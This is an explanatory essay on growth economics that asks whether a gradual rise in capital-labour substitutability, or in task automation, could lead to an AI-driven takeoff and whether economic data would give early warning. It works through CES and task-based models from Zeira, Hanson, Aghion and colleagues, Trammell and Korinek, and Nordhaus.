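# Can transformative AI be anticipated from a slow rise in the substitutability of labour?

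## What does the hypothesis say?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes an economic change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, whether in growth, wages or workers' share of income. Most forecasts of it start from the capabilities of AI systems. An older approach starts from the machines people have built since the eighteenth century. On this view, technology has slowly become a better replacement for human labour, AI continues the process, and ordinary statistics on wages, machines and incomes might show how far the process has gone.

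The hypothesis makes three claims:

1. Technology has become easier to substitute for labour, slowly, over two centuries or longer.
2. Such a rise, if it goes far enough, can end in a takeoff: a sharp and lasting increase in the growth rate, far above the roughly 2 per cent a year of the industrial era.
3. Economists can measure the rise early enough for the measurements to serve as a warning.

Each claim could be true while the others are false. Machines might go on taking over work for another two centuries while growth stays near 2 per cent. A sudden advance in AI that has little to do with any long trend might cause a takeoff. Or the trend might be real and lead to a takeoff, but not show up in the data until the takeoff has begun. No single paper defends all three claims, and economists who worked on one often had no interest in the others.

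### Elasticities, shares and tasks

Economists describe the output of an economy with a production function, Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of renting machines, firms have a reason to use more machinery per worker, but the size of the increase varies. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht describes firms that respond with 20 per cent more equipment relative to labour as very responsive. Other firms might manage only 5 per cent, because their machines need nearly as many workers to run them as before.

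The elasticity of substitution, σ, puts a number on this. It is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour when their relative price changes by one per cent. Albrecht's firms have a σ of about 2, and the sluggish ones a σ of about 0.5. The economist Devesh Raval gives the formal version, with w for the wage and r for the rental price of capital:

σ = d ln(K/L) / d ln(w/r)

σ matters because it affects who gets the income. The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. Suppose a firm spends £60 on wages for every £40 on machines, and wages rise by 10 per cent as before. If σ is 0.5, the firm sheds few workers and pays the rest more, so labour's share of its costs rises from 60 to about 61 per cent. If σ is 2, the firm moves so far towards machines that labour's share falls to about 58 per cent.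 If σ is exactly one, the shift towards machines offsets the higher wages, and labour's share stays at 60 per cent.

Inputs are gross complements if their elasticity of substitution is below one, and gross substitutes if it is above one. Trammell and Korinek (2020) give everyday examples in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. Food and other goods are gross complements. When food was much scarcer, its price was so high that people spent a larger share of their incomes on it. Factory-made and handmade goods are gross substitutes, since people spent a larger share of their incomes on factory goods as these became plentiful. Left and right shoes are an extreme case, with an elasticity of zero.

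Capital in modern economies accumulates faster than the workforce grows. If the two are gross complements, capital becomes cheap, while scarce labour limits output and is well paid. If they are gross substitutes, the capital share rises as capital accumulates, and capital can eventually drive growth by itself. The boundary between the two cases is an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one, so the claim about takeoff uses that value as its threshold. The standard view is that present economies are below it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, contrasts this view with Thomas Piketty's argument that capital and labour have historically been gross substitutes.

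The term "gross substitute" refers to shares of income. A machine that is a gross substitute for labour can still raise wages, because total output may grow faster than labour's share of it shrinks. In the textbook case with only capital and labour, more capital raises the wage unless the two are perfect substitutes (infinite σ).

For calculations economists often assume that σ is constant, which gives the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function:

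Y = [a(A_K K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)(A_L L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here a is a weight between zero and one. A_K stands for capital-augmenting technology, which acts like having more machines, and A_L for labour-augmenting technology, which acts like having more workers. If firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, the capital share divided by the labour share equals

[a/(1−a)] × [(A_K K)/(A_L L)]^((σ−1)/σ)

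The exponent is negative when σ is below one, so extra capital then lowers the capital share. It turns positive above one.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is a looser measure of technical progress. TFP growth is the part of output growth that increases in the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. If both inputs grow by 1 per cent in a year and output grows by 3 per cent, TFP growth accounts for the other 2 percentage points.

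One can also divide production into tasks, meaning steps that either a person or a machine could in principle perform. The automated share, β, is the fraction of tasks that capital performs. The automation rate is the fraction of the tasks people still perform that firms automate in a year. If half of all tasks are automated and the automation rate is 2 per cent, β rises from 50 to 51 per cent over the year.

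### Two meanings of substitutability

"Technology is getting better at replacing labour" can therefore mean that σ is rising or that β is rising. Writers on AI switch between these meanings, and the difference matters for nearly all the evidence.

If a bakery owner buys a kneading machine, a task passes from a person to capital and β rises. If the owner instead refits the kitchen with equipment that runs well with either four attendants or two, the bakery can employ fewer people when wages rise and more when they fall. σ is then higher, even though no task has passed wholly to a machine.

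In a whole economy, β can rise while σ, the elasticity between capital and labour, stays constant. In the task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, β climbs towards 100 per cent while σ stays at the same value below one. An economist who estimated σ every year in that economy would find no trend. The two are also measured differently. Economists estimate σ from how firms' use of capital and labour responds to prices, and β from some kind of inventory of what people and machines do.

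### Where the ideas come from

The idea that high wages encourage mechanisation goes back at least to the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk, whose *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962) connected Americans' preference for machinery with the high cost of American labour. Joseph Zeira built the idea into a theory of growth. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), he studied inventions that save labour but require more capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. In *Machines as Engines of Growth* (2005), he considered the world economy and continuing automation, and credited the underlying idea to Habakkuk and the economist David Champernowne.

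The 2005 model works as follows. Workers with simple tools can make each of a long list of goods, and for each good somebody could invent a machine to replace them. The machine needs m units of capital per unit of the good. The old method needs l units of labour and a smaller amount of capital, k. Producers switch when

w/R ≥ (m − k)/l

where R is the cost of a unit of capital. In words, the wage must be high enough, relative to the cost of capital, to justify the extra capital per worker saved. Once one good goes over to machines its output rises, which makes the workers who produce the other goods more valuable and raises their wages. Higher wages justify the next, more expensive machine.

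Zeira's model explains well why automation might continue for centuries, and it fits the claim about history if substitutability means β. It doesn't support the claim about takeoff, because growth settles at a constant rate even when productivity is high enough for machines to spread to ever more goods. If productivity is too low, mechanisation stops partway or never begins.

The takeoff part of the hypothesis begins with the economist Robin Hanson, who asked in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) what would happen to growth if machines could fully replace human workers. In his fuller 2001 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, every job complements every other, so a computer that does one job well makes the human in the next job more valuable. Computers take over jobs gradually as they get cheaper, with no single date on which machine intelligence is invented.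 While they do few jobs, wages rise with output. Once they do most jobs, growth is much faster, partly because the supply of machine workers can expand as quickly as demand for them. In the simplest version of the model, with computer prices halving every two years and other values that Hanson considered conservative, growth in world output rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year. Hanson also cited a projection from historical growth rates that put a change of roughly this size around 2025, with large uncertainty, but no such change happened that year.

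Hanson's approach fits the first claim less well than it seems to. Trammell and Korinek, discussing a model that Hanson inspired, point out that machines that substitute perfectly for people might be feasible all along but too expensive to build. Firms would then start to build them when a relative price crossed a threshold, and substitutability would not have to rise.

Other economists worked on σ itself. John Hicks introduced the concept in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) to study how income is divided, and growth theorists later tended to treat it as a fixed feature of technology. De La Grandville (2007), in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, argued that a higher σ raises income per person much as technical progress does, and suggested that a rising σ might explain part of the growth miracles in Asia. In their chapter *Capital-labour substitution and economic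 growth*, de La Grandville and Solow (2016) considered the rise in capital per worker, which has probably been going on since settled farming first let people accumulate capital on a large scale. Growth theory had concentrated on technical change to explain this rise, and they proposed looking at a changing σ.

Kemnitz and Knoblach (2020), in *Endogenous Sigma-Augmenting Technological Change*, come closest to the claim about history in its elasticity sense. They hold that σ has been rising in the United States, and in their model it rises because firms fund research that may lead to production methods with a higher σ. Their model has no takeoff either, because the incentive to innovate fades as capital becomes abundant. Research stops after a finite number of successes, and the economy settles at a higher level of output.

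Aghion and colleagues model AI as the latest form of an automation process that is at least 200 years old and runs from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. Jones and Tonetti take the same view, citing combine harvesters that replaced hand threshing and software that replaced typists and travel agents. This approach is useful because it lets economists use the historical record to constrain their models of AI, but it assumes that AI will resemble earlier automation, which anyone who expects a break with the past will dispute. Both teams emphasise weak links, which are essential tasks whose slow improvement limits total output however productive the other tasks become.

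The claim about warning has the least precedent of the three. William Nordhaus came closest to it in "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021). The paper lists signs that should precede a takeoff (Nordhaus's "economic singularity"), such as a rising growth rate and a rising capital share, and checks the data for them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later and shorter version of their survey, see a limit to such tests. They note that conventional indicators may give very little notice if the takeoff begins with AI that automates research.

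### The Kaldor facts

Anyone who believes the claim about history has to explain two regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed in 1957: over the long run, output per person in industrial economies grows at a roughly constant rate, and the labour share stays roughly constant. Growth has been about 2 per cent a year in the leading economies, and labour has received around two thirds of income. These "Kaldor facts" are approximations, and Solow once questioned whether they were facts. They also describe only the industrial era, since growth was far slower before it. Still, they have held well enough for economists to build most of modern growth theory around them.

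The simplest theory of automation predicts that growth and capital's share of income both rise as more tasks are automated. Aghion and colleagues reduce Zeira's 1998 model to the production function Y = A K^β L^(1−β), in which β is both the share of tasks automated and capital's share of income. If the technology term A grows at rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−β), because better technology raises output, some of which is invested in capital, which raises output again. If g is 1 per cent a year, output per worker grows at 1.5 per cent with a third of tasks automated, 2 per cent with half and 10 per cent with nine tenths. Two centuries of spreading machinery should therefore have steadily raised both growth and the capital share, but neither moved much for most of the twentieth century.

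Economists have proposed two main solutions. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep β roughly constant. Aghion and colleagues allow β to rise but assume that tasks are gross complements. Automated goods then become so cheap that their share of spending falls even as their number grows, and the tasks still done by people keep their share of income.

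Which of these explanations is right matters for the claim about warning. If new tasks have kept pace with automation, β has not been rising and there is no long trend to extrapolate. If weak links have masked the trend, β can rise for generations with little effect on growth or the labour share, the two series economists watch most closely.

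## Why might a gradual rise end in a sudden takeoff?

The claim about takeoff depends on how a production function behaves as σ rises past one. If the number of workers and the state of technology stay the same, the CES function becomes

Y/Y₀ = [a(K/K₀)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₀ and K₀ are initial output and capital, and a is capital's initial share of income. The outer exponent divides by zero at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, Y/Y₀ = (K/K₀)^a.

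Suppose that capital begins with a third of income, and that the economy then multiplies its capital by 1,000 without adding a single worker.

| σ | Output rises | Capital share afterwards | Wages rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 0.05% | 2.2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 33% | 10-fold |
| 1.25 | 31-fold | 67% | 16-fold |
| 2 | 126-fold | 94% | 11-fold |

At σ = 0.5, output can never rise more than 1.5-fold, however many machines the economy adds, because there is nobody to run the extra ones. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but each doubling of capital raises output by only 26 per cent. When σ is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income and each doubling raises output by a larger percentage than the last. Wages rise in every row, though they rise less at σ = 2 than at 1.25, because the extra machines depend less on workers. If machines and workers were perfect substitutes, output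 would rise 334-fold and wages would not change.

These effects change gradually as σ passes one. In the same example, output rises 7.7-fold at σ = 0.95, 10-fold at σ = 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case) and 13-fold at σ = 1.05. If σ rose from 0.95 to 1.05 over fifty years in an economy that already had the thousandfold increase in capital, this would add about one percentage point a year to growth, which is a lot by historical standards but not a takeoff.

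De La Grandville nevertheless argues that values of σ around one are special. He and Solow found numerically that the curve of income per person against σ has a single point of inflexion, though they could offer this only as a conjecture. He places economies with a σ between 0.8 and 1.2 close to that point, where a change in σ has its largest effect. This is a reason to expect faster growth while σ passes through that range, but growth would slow again afterwards.

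### Growth from accumulation alone

For a lasting change in the growth rate, capital has to be able to drive growth without more workers or better technology. Each year the economy invests a fraction s of its output and loses a fraction δ of its capital to wear, so capital grows at the rate

s(Y/K) − δ

As capital accumulates, each machine has fewer workers to go with it, and output per unit of capital, Y/K, falls. If σ is one or less, Y/K falls towards zero, and at some point investment does no more than replace what wears out. If σ is above one, Y/K has a floor. When K is very large, the term (1−a) in the CES function becomes negligible, which leaves Y/K = (Y₀/K₀) × a^(σ/(σ−1)). Growth can go on for ever only if investment still exceeds wear at that floor:

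s × (Y₀/K₀) × a^(σ/(σ−1)) > δ

An economy roughly like a modern one might invest 21 per cent of output, have capital worth three years of output, and lose 5 per cent of that capital to wear each year. Investment then adds 7 per cent a year to the capital stock, for net growth of 2 per cent. With a capital share of one third, the factor a^(σ/(σ−1)) is about six millionths at σ = 1.1, so the 7 per cent eventually shrinks to almost nothing. It shrinks to 0.03 per cent at σ = 1.25 and to 0.8 per cent at σ = 2. All three are far below the 5 per cent needed to replace worn-out capital.

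Even perfect substitutes fail, at 2.3 per cent. Trammell and Korinek picture the productivity of capital in that case as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, which in this economy is one ninth. Growth would continue only if people invested more than 45 per cent of output. Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth from perfect substitution unless saving is negligible or machines replicate slowly. The second exception matters more than it may seem to, because capital as productive as today's would replicate too slowly.

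Easier substitution can keep growth from fading out, but on its own it does not make growth accelerate. John Pitchford analysed the case of σ above one in a paper reprinted in *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky, 2004). He found that with enough saving and slow population growth, income can grow faster than the labour force for ever, and a higher saving rate raises growth permanently, which it cannot do in the Cobb–Douglas case. But growth depends on Y/K, which keeps falling towards its floor, so the long-run growth rate is the lowest the economy ever has.

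De La Grandville turned the condition around and asked how high σ has to be. Counting income after depreciation, and with a population that grows at rate n, he puts the threshold at

σ̂ = 1 / [1 + ln a / ln(s/n)]

The threshold is lower when people save more, when capital has a larger share or when population grows more slowly. Solow had already covered the case of σ = 2 in 1956. If labour-augmenting technology improves at rate g, n + g replaces n in the formula for the threshold. Above the threshold, income per person grows permanently at s × a^(σ/(σ−1)) − n, which is faster than g.

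With a saving rate of 20 per cent, a capital share of 30 per cent, population growth of 1 per cent and technical progress of 1.5 per cent, the formula gives a threshold for σ of about 2.4. However, the formula measures capital in units that make it equal to annual output at the start. If capital is instead worth three years of output, the formula should use a third of the saving rate, and then no value of σ is high enough. De la Grandville and Solow note that theorists have known since the beginnings of modern growth theory that growth is possible without technical progress if diminishing returns to capital are very weak. The arithmetic suggests that diminishing returns would have to be weaker than any plausible change in σ could make them.

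A shift of income towards capital could raise the saving rate, because capital owners save more of their income than wage earners do, according to work that Trammell and Korinek cite. Irmen and Klump separate two effects of a higher σ. It always raises efficiency, but its effect through the distribution of income can speed growth up or slow it down, depending on who saves. For example, Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou (2001), in *Elasticity of Substitution and Growth*, use a model of overlapping generations in which young people save out of their wages and old people spend what they have saved. In that model, the usual link between a higher σ and higher output reverses once capital and labour are fairly substitutable. Changes in saving could therefore help or hurt growth, but saving would have to more than double to meet the condition even for perfect substitutes.

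### Machines that keep improving

If capital-augmenting technology improves steadily, the lower bound on Y/K rises in proportion and, for any σ above one, eventually exceeds depreciation. Capital can then grow by itself, and it grows faster every year.

Trammell and Korinek explain why capital-augmenting technology has mattered less so far. While scarce labour limits output, inventors earn more from labour-augmenting technology. Once capital and labour are gross substitutes, inventors earn more by improving machines, because capital is plentiful and no longer needs labour to be useful. A rise of σ past one could therefore redirect research as well as change how output depends on capital and labour. In their example with perfect substitutes, the stock of robots might double in one year and triple in the next. Richer people might choose to save less, but under standard assumptions about preferences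 the saving rate cannot fall quickly enough to stop growth from accelerating.

The delay can still be long. In the economy described above, capital-augmenting progress of 10 per cent a year would take about fifty years to lift the floor above depreciation if σ were 1.25, and nearly 120 years if σ were 1.1. An economy could therefore look normal for decades after σ rises above one.

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, simulated an economy with constant labour, capital-augmenting progress of 10 per cent a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between labour and information capital, such as computers (settings as quoted in Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model*). In the simulation, capital's share of income rises slowly and growth accelerates, although the rate of innovation stays constant.

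Applying Nordhaus's two rates to the example economy, with its capital share of one third and saving rate of 21 per cent, reproduces the pace. Output grows by 4 per cent a year at first, 7 per cent after twenty years and 13 per cent after forty, and growth passes 20 per cent early in the sixth decade. Capital's share of income reaches one half after twenty-five years. This calculation favours a takeoff because it applies the 10 per cent rate to buildings and vehicles as well as computers.

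So this mechanism does end in a takeoff, but a slow one. A statistician in the example economy would see the capital share climb by about four percentage points in the first six or seven years, and would have decades of such readings before growth reached 20 per cent. If a takeoff has to come this way, the claim about warning looks strong. (Nordhaus's own tests, using data up to the late 2010s, mostly pointed away from one.)

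The capital share would be no guide in one exceptional case. Trammell and Korinek consider machines that can build more machines without human help but cannot so easily replace people in making consumer goods. If the production of consumer goods is Cobb–Douglas, labour keeps a constant share of the income from it, while consumption grows ever faster as capital multiplies. They set the case aside because it needs an elasticity of substitution of exactly one in consumer goods. An elasticity slightly below one would hold consumption back in the long run, though the early years might look much the same.

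### Robots that are not yet worth building

In the models so far, machines gradually become better substitutes or more productive, and the economy responds as they do. A different line of thought starts with Hanson, whose computers can do human work from the outset but cost too much. Trammell and Korinek reduce the idea to one equation:

Y = A(zK)^α × (L + θ(1−z)K)^(1−α)

A is the general level of technology. Firms use a fraction z of their capital as ordinary equipment and the rest as robots. One unit of robot capital does the work of θ people, so fully replacing one person takes 1/θ units. The exponent α is equipment's share of income, about one third.

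To see when firms build robots, compare what one more unit of capital adds to output in each use. As equipment it adds αY/(zK). As a robot it adds θ(1−α)Y/(L + θ(1−z)K). While there are no robots, z equals one, and the first robot is worth building when

θ(1−α)Y/L > αY/K

which rearranges to

K/L > [α/(1−α)] × (1/θ)

With α at one third, robots become worthwhile when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. If capital per worker is £200,000 and grows by 2 per cent a year, a robot that costs £1 million will become worth building in about 46 years, even if nobody improves it. Wages rise as capital accumulates, until a person costs more to employ than a very expensive machine. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if people can build machines for every kind of work, whatever the price, rapid growth and a collapsing labour share will probably come at some point, even if the data show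 no sign of them.

Before the threshold, z stays at one and the equation is the ordinary Cobb–Douglas function. Even with perfect measurements, an economist would find σ equal to one, a constant capital share, steady growth and no robots, both a century before the threshold and a year before it. Wages do keep rising relative to the cost of capital, but this happens in any growing economy, and it is informative only to someone who knows what a robot would cost. National accounts don't record a price for a machine that nobody buys, so that figure would have to come from an engineer's estimate, if one exists.

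After the threshold, firms divide new capital between equipment and robots so that both earn the same return. Output becomes proportional to K + L/θ, and people and capital become perfect substitutes at the margin, so additional capital no longer raises wages. The elasticity of substitution that an economist would measure between capital and human labour jumps from one to infinity.

Some parts of the economy may change more abruptly than others. Suppose the robot's price never falls, and general technology improves just fast enough to have given growth of 2 per cent. Wage growth drops from 2 to 1.3 per cent at once, and the capital share, after generations without a trend, starts to rise by about five percentage points a decade. Output growth rises gradually from 2 per cent. At the saving and depreciation rates used earlier, it reaches only about 3 per cent after fifty years, because the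 robots wear out almost as fast as the economy can build them.

If the price of a robot instead halves every two years, as Hanson assumed for computers, growth reaches about 9 per cent two years after the threshold and 20 per cent after five. By then capital takes more than three quarters of income, and wages are falling by about 10 per cent a year because people compete with machines that keep getting cheaper. Trammell and Korinek give the general rule that wages fall if robots' productivity grows more than 1/α times as fast as general technology, or more than three times as fast when α is one third.

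A takeoff thus comes without warning in both cases, but it develops slowly if only rising wages drive it and quickly if falling robot prices do. A long stable record is little help in predicting either kind, because the model produces exactly that record until the threshold.

In Hanson's simplest model, computers go from a minor role to competing for all human jobs at once. To meet the obvious objection that no single robot will become able to do every job on the same day, he built a second version in which people's advantage over computers varies from job to job. Computers start with the jobs where that advantage is smallest. He supposed that the advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, that computer prices halve every two years, and that output per person grows by an average of 22 per cent a year while computers go from a quarter of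 all jobs to three quarters. That transition then takes four years.

This version allows some warning, because computers take some jobs before others. Four years is not long, though, and the figure depends on the factor of three, which Hanson chose as an example. The transition would take longer if people's advantage over computers varied more widely, or if computer prices fell more slowly. It would also be milder if people insisted that humans provide some services. When such services keep a weight of 5 per cent in production, the economy in Hanson's model doubles every 27 months after the transition, compared with 18 months without them and 16 years before it.

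He also tried a version in which technology improves with experience, so that faster growth brings faster progress. Of all the models here, this one comes closest to showing a small, gradual change with a sudden effect. If the weight of human labour in production falls from 25 to 24.1 per cent, with computers taking up the difference, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. In the version with a fixed rate of progress, the same change shortens it only to 14 years. At 24 per cent, growth no longer settles at a steady rate but accelerates without limit.

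Hanson left this version aside to stay conservative, which seems wise. The result comes from dividing by a number close to zero, and that number depends on how quickly computers get cheaper as people build more of them. Hanson set the exponent for this at 0.89. At 0.85, the same shift away from human labour would raise growth from about 2.7 to 4.7 per cent, a large increase but not an explosion. The model shows that a sudden response is possible, but nobody knows such exponents to two decimal places, so we can hardly use it to locate the threshold.

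### Land and other fixed inputs

All these results assume that the economy can add more of everything except people. Land is the traditional counterexample, and "land" can stand for energy, minerals and anything else in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek add it to production with a constant share of income, λ. If machines can replace people fully, the growth rate no longer rises without limit. It settles at

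g/λ

where g is the growth rate of TFP. They put the natural resource share at no more than 5 per cent. With g at 1.33 per cent, which supports growth of about 2 per cent in an economy without robots, long-run growth would be about 27 per cent a year. With a land share of 10 per cent it would be 13 per cent, and with 20 per cent it would be less than 7. A similar limit explains why growth in Hanson's main model stops at 45 per cent. His exponents on labour, computers and other capital add up to 0.77, so doubling all of them less than doubles output. When he raised the exponents by a fifth, the doubling time fell from 18 months to less than six.

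Land does more damage to wages than to growth, because a growing population of machines crowds onto the same land and the contribution of each additional worker, human or mechanical, tends to fall. Suppose that all technical progress goes into machines. Wages then rise in the long run only if

σ < 1/λ

With a land share of 5 per cent, σ has to be below 20. Most degrees of gross substitution meet this condition easily, but perfect substitution does not, and wages fall towards zero. If technology improves people and machines equally, wages under perfect substitution stagnate instead. A person then earns what an equivalent robot earns, and investors keep building robots until the return is only just enough to persuade them to save.

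Trammell and Korinek point out that scarce skills can play the same part as land. If machines replace some kinds of work and the displaced workers cannot learn the skills still in demand, their wages can fall even while total wages rise.

Assuming that land's share of income stays constant is convenient, but perhaps generous about growth. If land is a gross complement to everything else, its share rises as the economy grows, and land eventually stops growth however good the machines are. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this limit is near. The resource share is small and not clearly rising, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a takeoff to start, but weaker evidence of how long it could last. If energy use kept pace with output at 27 per cent a year, it would match all of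 that sunlight in about 36 years.

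## How does automating tasks one by one differ from a rising elasticity?

Most of the routes to a takeoff described so far depend on machines that can replace people in general, though real machines mostly replace people at particular tasks. A combine harvester cuts and threshes grain, but somebody still has to repair the harvester and sell the grain. In task models, which start from this fact, automation can go on for centuries without any change in σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

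### The task model

Aghion and colleagues divide production into a very large number of equally important tasks. Write Y_i for the amount of task i that gets done, and ε for the elasticity of substitution across tasks. Output is then

Y = [average over all tasks of Y_i^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

In this model, one unit of labour can do one unit of any task, and one unit of capital can do the same on a fraction β of the tasks, the automated ones. Capital and labour are therefore perfect substitutes within an automated task, but the tasks themselves are gross complements because the elasticity of substitution between them, ε, is below one.

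As long as capital is plentiful, firms leave the automated tasks entirely to machines and put every worker on the rest. All tasks are alike, so each automated task gets K/β units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1−β) units of labour. Substituting these amounts gives

Y = [β(K/β)^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−β)(L/(1−β))^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Collecting the terms in β turns this into a CES function of the kind introduced earlier:

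Y = [(A_K K)^((ε−1)/ε) + (A_L L)^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

with A_K = β^(−1/(1−ε)) and A_L = (1−β)^(−1/(1−ε))

If ε is 0.5, A_K is 1/β² and A_L is 1/(1−β)². When β rises, A_L goes up and A_K goes down, so automation has the same effect on output as a technology that makes workers more productive and machines less productive. Aghion and colleagues describe automation as labour-augmenting and "capital-depleting", a result they call surprising because one would expect automation to augment capital. The result depends on tasks being complements. It reverses if ε is above one, and if ε is exactly one the same steps lead back to Zeira's production function.

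A hypothetical factory has 100 tasks, 120 workers and 1,260 identical machines, which can do 60 of the tasks. Each automated task has 21 machines and each of the other 40 has three workers, so the human tasks limit production. Suppose the machines become able to do ten more tasks. Each automated task then has 18 machines instead of 21, which reduces output only slightly, but each human task has four workers instead of three. With the elasticity across tasks still at 0.5, output rises by 42 per cent and the wage by 14 per cent. The return on a machine nearly triples because the machines can be used for more tasks, and capital's share of income rises from 18 to 34 per cent.

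That higher return gives the owner a reason to buy machines. If the factory ends up with 2.4 times as many, capital's share returns to 18 per cent, and output and wages are both 78 per cent higher than at the start. A_L rises by the same factor, (40/30)² ≈ 1.78. Automation raises the capital share, but accumulating capital lowers it again as machine work becomes cheaper.

Computers illustrate the downward push. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently, while computing power grew enormously. They also calculate that A_L in the same sector grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023 and A_K shrank by 1.0 per cent a year, which is what capital depletion predicts. The economist Alwyn Young had found a similar pattern earlier. A_K did grow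 in agriculture and in computer manufacturing, where machines may have improved fast enough to outweigh the depletion. The estimates of A_K and A_L are residuals, calculated from income shares on the assumption of perfect competition, so they also include any error in measuring capital.

### Steady growth with ever less left to automate

Suppose that firms automate a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year. A_L then grows at the rate

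x/(1−ε)

With ε at 0.5 and x at 1 per cent, this is 2 per cent a year, the growth rate of the industrial era. Nothing else in the economy has to improve. In the long run output and capital grow at the same 2 per cent, and the capital share settles at

(s/(g+δ))^((ε−1)/ε)

where g is the growth rate, and s and δ are again the rates of investment and depreciation. In the last section's example economy, with s at 21 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, the bracket is 0.21/0.07, or 3, and the capital share is one third. Labour thus keeps two thirds of income even when machines do almost everything.

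Getting there takes a long time, however. If the example economy begins with 60 per cent of its tasks automated, and with a capital stock that fits its investment rate, the equations give roughly this path:

| Year | Automated share (β) | Output growth | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 50 | 76% | 1.9% | 19% |
| 100 | 85% | 1.9% | 24% |
| 200 | 95% | 2.0% | 30% |
| 300 | 98% | 2.0% | 32% |

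An economist could not detect automation from growth or from σ, which equals ε in every year. But the capital share changes by 12 percentage points in the first century and only later becomes nearly constant. This version of the model therefore fits the Kaldor facts best if most tasks were automated long ago.

Improvements in existing machines can make the fit closer. In a model by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024), which Jones and Tonetti summarise, automation raises the capital share while these improvements lower it, and the two effects can cancel while automation is still far from complete. Aghion and colleagues mention the same possibility, but say an exact balance looks unlikely at first sight unless something in the economy brings it about.

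Their other simulations are less reassuring for anyone who hopes to read the trend from one series. In one, general technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and automation proceeds at just the pace that keeps the capital share constant for 150 years. Output then grows at

g_A + β × g_K

where g_A is the growth rate of general technology and g_K that of capital. As β rises, so does growth, with no change in the capital share at all. In another simulation, thirty-year periods of automation alternate with thirty-year pauses, and the capital share rises and falls with them. A few decades of a rising capital share could then be a phase in a cycle. Aghion and colleagues conclude that in general either growth or the capital share will tend to rise, and sometimes both.

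*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a different result in a model where firms automate by accumulating data. Tasks are complements there too, but automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the falling cost of machine work, and production ends up driven entirely by capital. Weak links can therefore hide centuries of automation from the aggregate data, depending on how fast automation spreads relative to how fast capital accumulates and machines improve.

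In the last section's CES economy, a σ above one removes the limit that labour places on output. In the task economy, automation raises that limit but removes it only when the last task is automated. With ε at 0.5 and unlimited machinery, output can be at most 1/(1−β)² times what the same workers could produce with no machines. That is 100 times at 90 per cent automation and 10,000 times at 99 per cent.

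### Tasks at the margin

In the model so far, engineering decides which tasks machines can do, and machines do those tasks much more cheaply than people. A small change in wages moves no task from one to the other. Real firms have some tasks for which a person and a machine cost about the same, and when wages rise they can hand these to machines. This gives them a further way to substitute capital for labour, so σ is larger than ε. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, gives a formula that, for a single kind of labour, amounts to

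σ = ε + m/(capital share)

Here m is the percentage by which labour's weight in production falls when a 1 per cent rise in wages causes marginal tasks to be reassigned. If ε is 0.5, the capital share is one third and m is 0.1, then σ is 0.8. Raising m to 0.2 raises σ to 1.1, even though the tasks are just as complementary as before. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates of σ as an upper limit for ε, and use an ε of 0.3 in their main calculations.

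The formula connects the two meanings of substitutability. σ can rise because a technology brings many tasks close to the margin, for instance software that could do most office work at slightly more than a clerk's wage. But a σ above one is then weaker evidence for growth from capital alone than it is in a CES economy, because the argument for such growth requires σ to stay above one however much capital accumulates. If σ is 1.1 because many tasks are at the margin, it will fall back towards 0.5 when firms have automated them and few others are close to it.

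A σ below one gives workers little reassurance, either. Restrepo shows that automation lowers the labour share of the firms that adopt it, relative to other firms, whatever the value of σ. The elasticity describes how firms respond to prices with a given technology, whereas automation changes the technology by shifting weight in production from labour to capital.

Jones and Tonetti also argue that if firms automate a task as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, the switch itself does not raise productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines usually improve faster than people do. Where automation happens this way, the number of automated tasks should rise before productivity does, which gives some support to the claim that transformative AI would come with warning. This order would not hold for a machine that is far cheaper than people from the start.

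### When automation outruns capital

The task model assumes that capital is plentiful. Each automated task must have more machines than each human task has workers, or K/β > L/(1−β). Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens when this fails. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. The condition fails when

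β ≥ (K/L)/(1 + K/L)

The factory began with 10.5 machines per worker, which puts the limit at 91.3 per cent of tasks. If it automates 92 tasks without buying more machines, the remaining eight tasks have 15 workers each, while each automated task has fewer than 14 machines. The factory would produce more by moving some workers back to the automated tasks, where each does the same work as a machine and earns the same. Capital and labour are then perfect substitutes at the margin, although eight tasks still need people. The limit is the same for every value of ε, so even strong complementarity between tasks does not protect wages beyond it.

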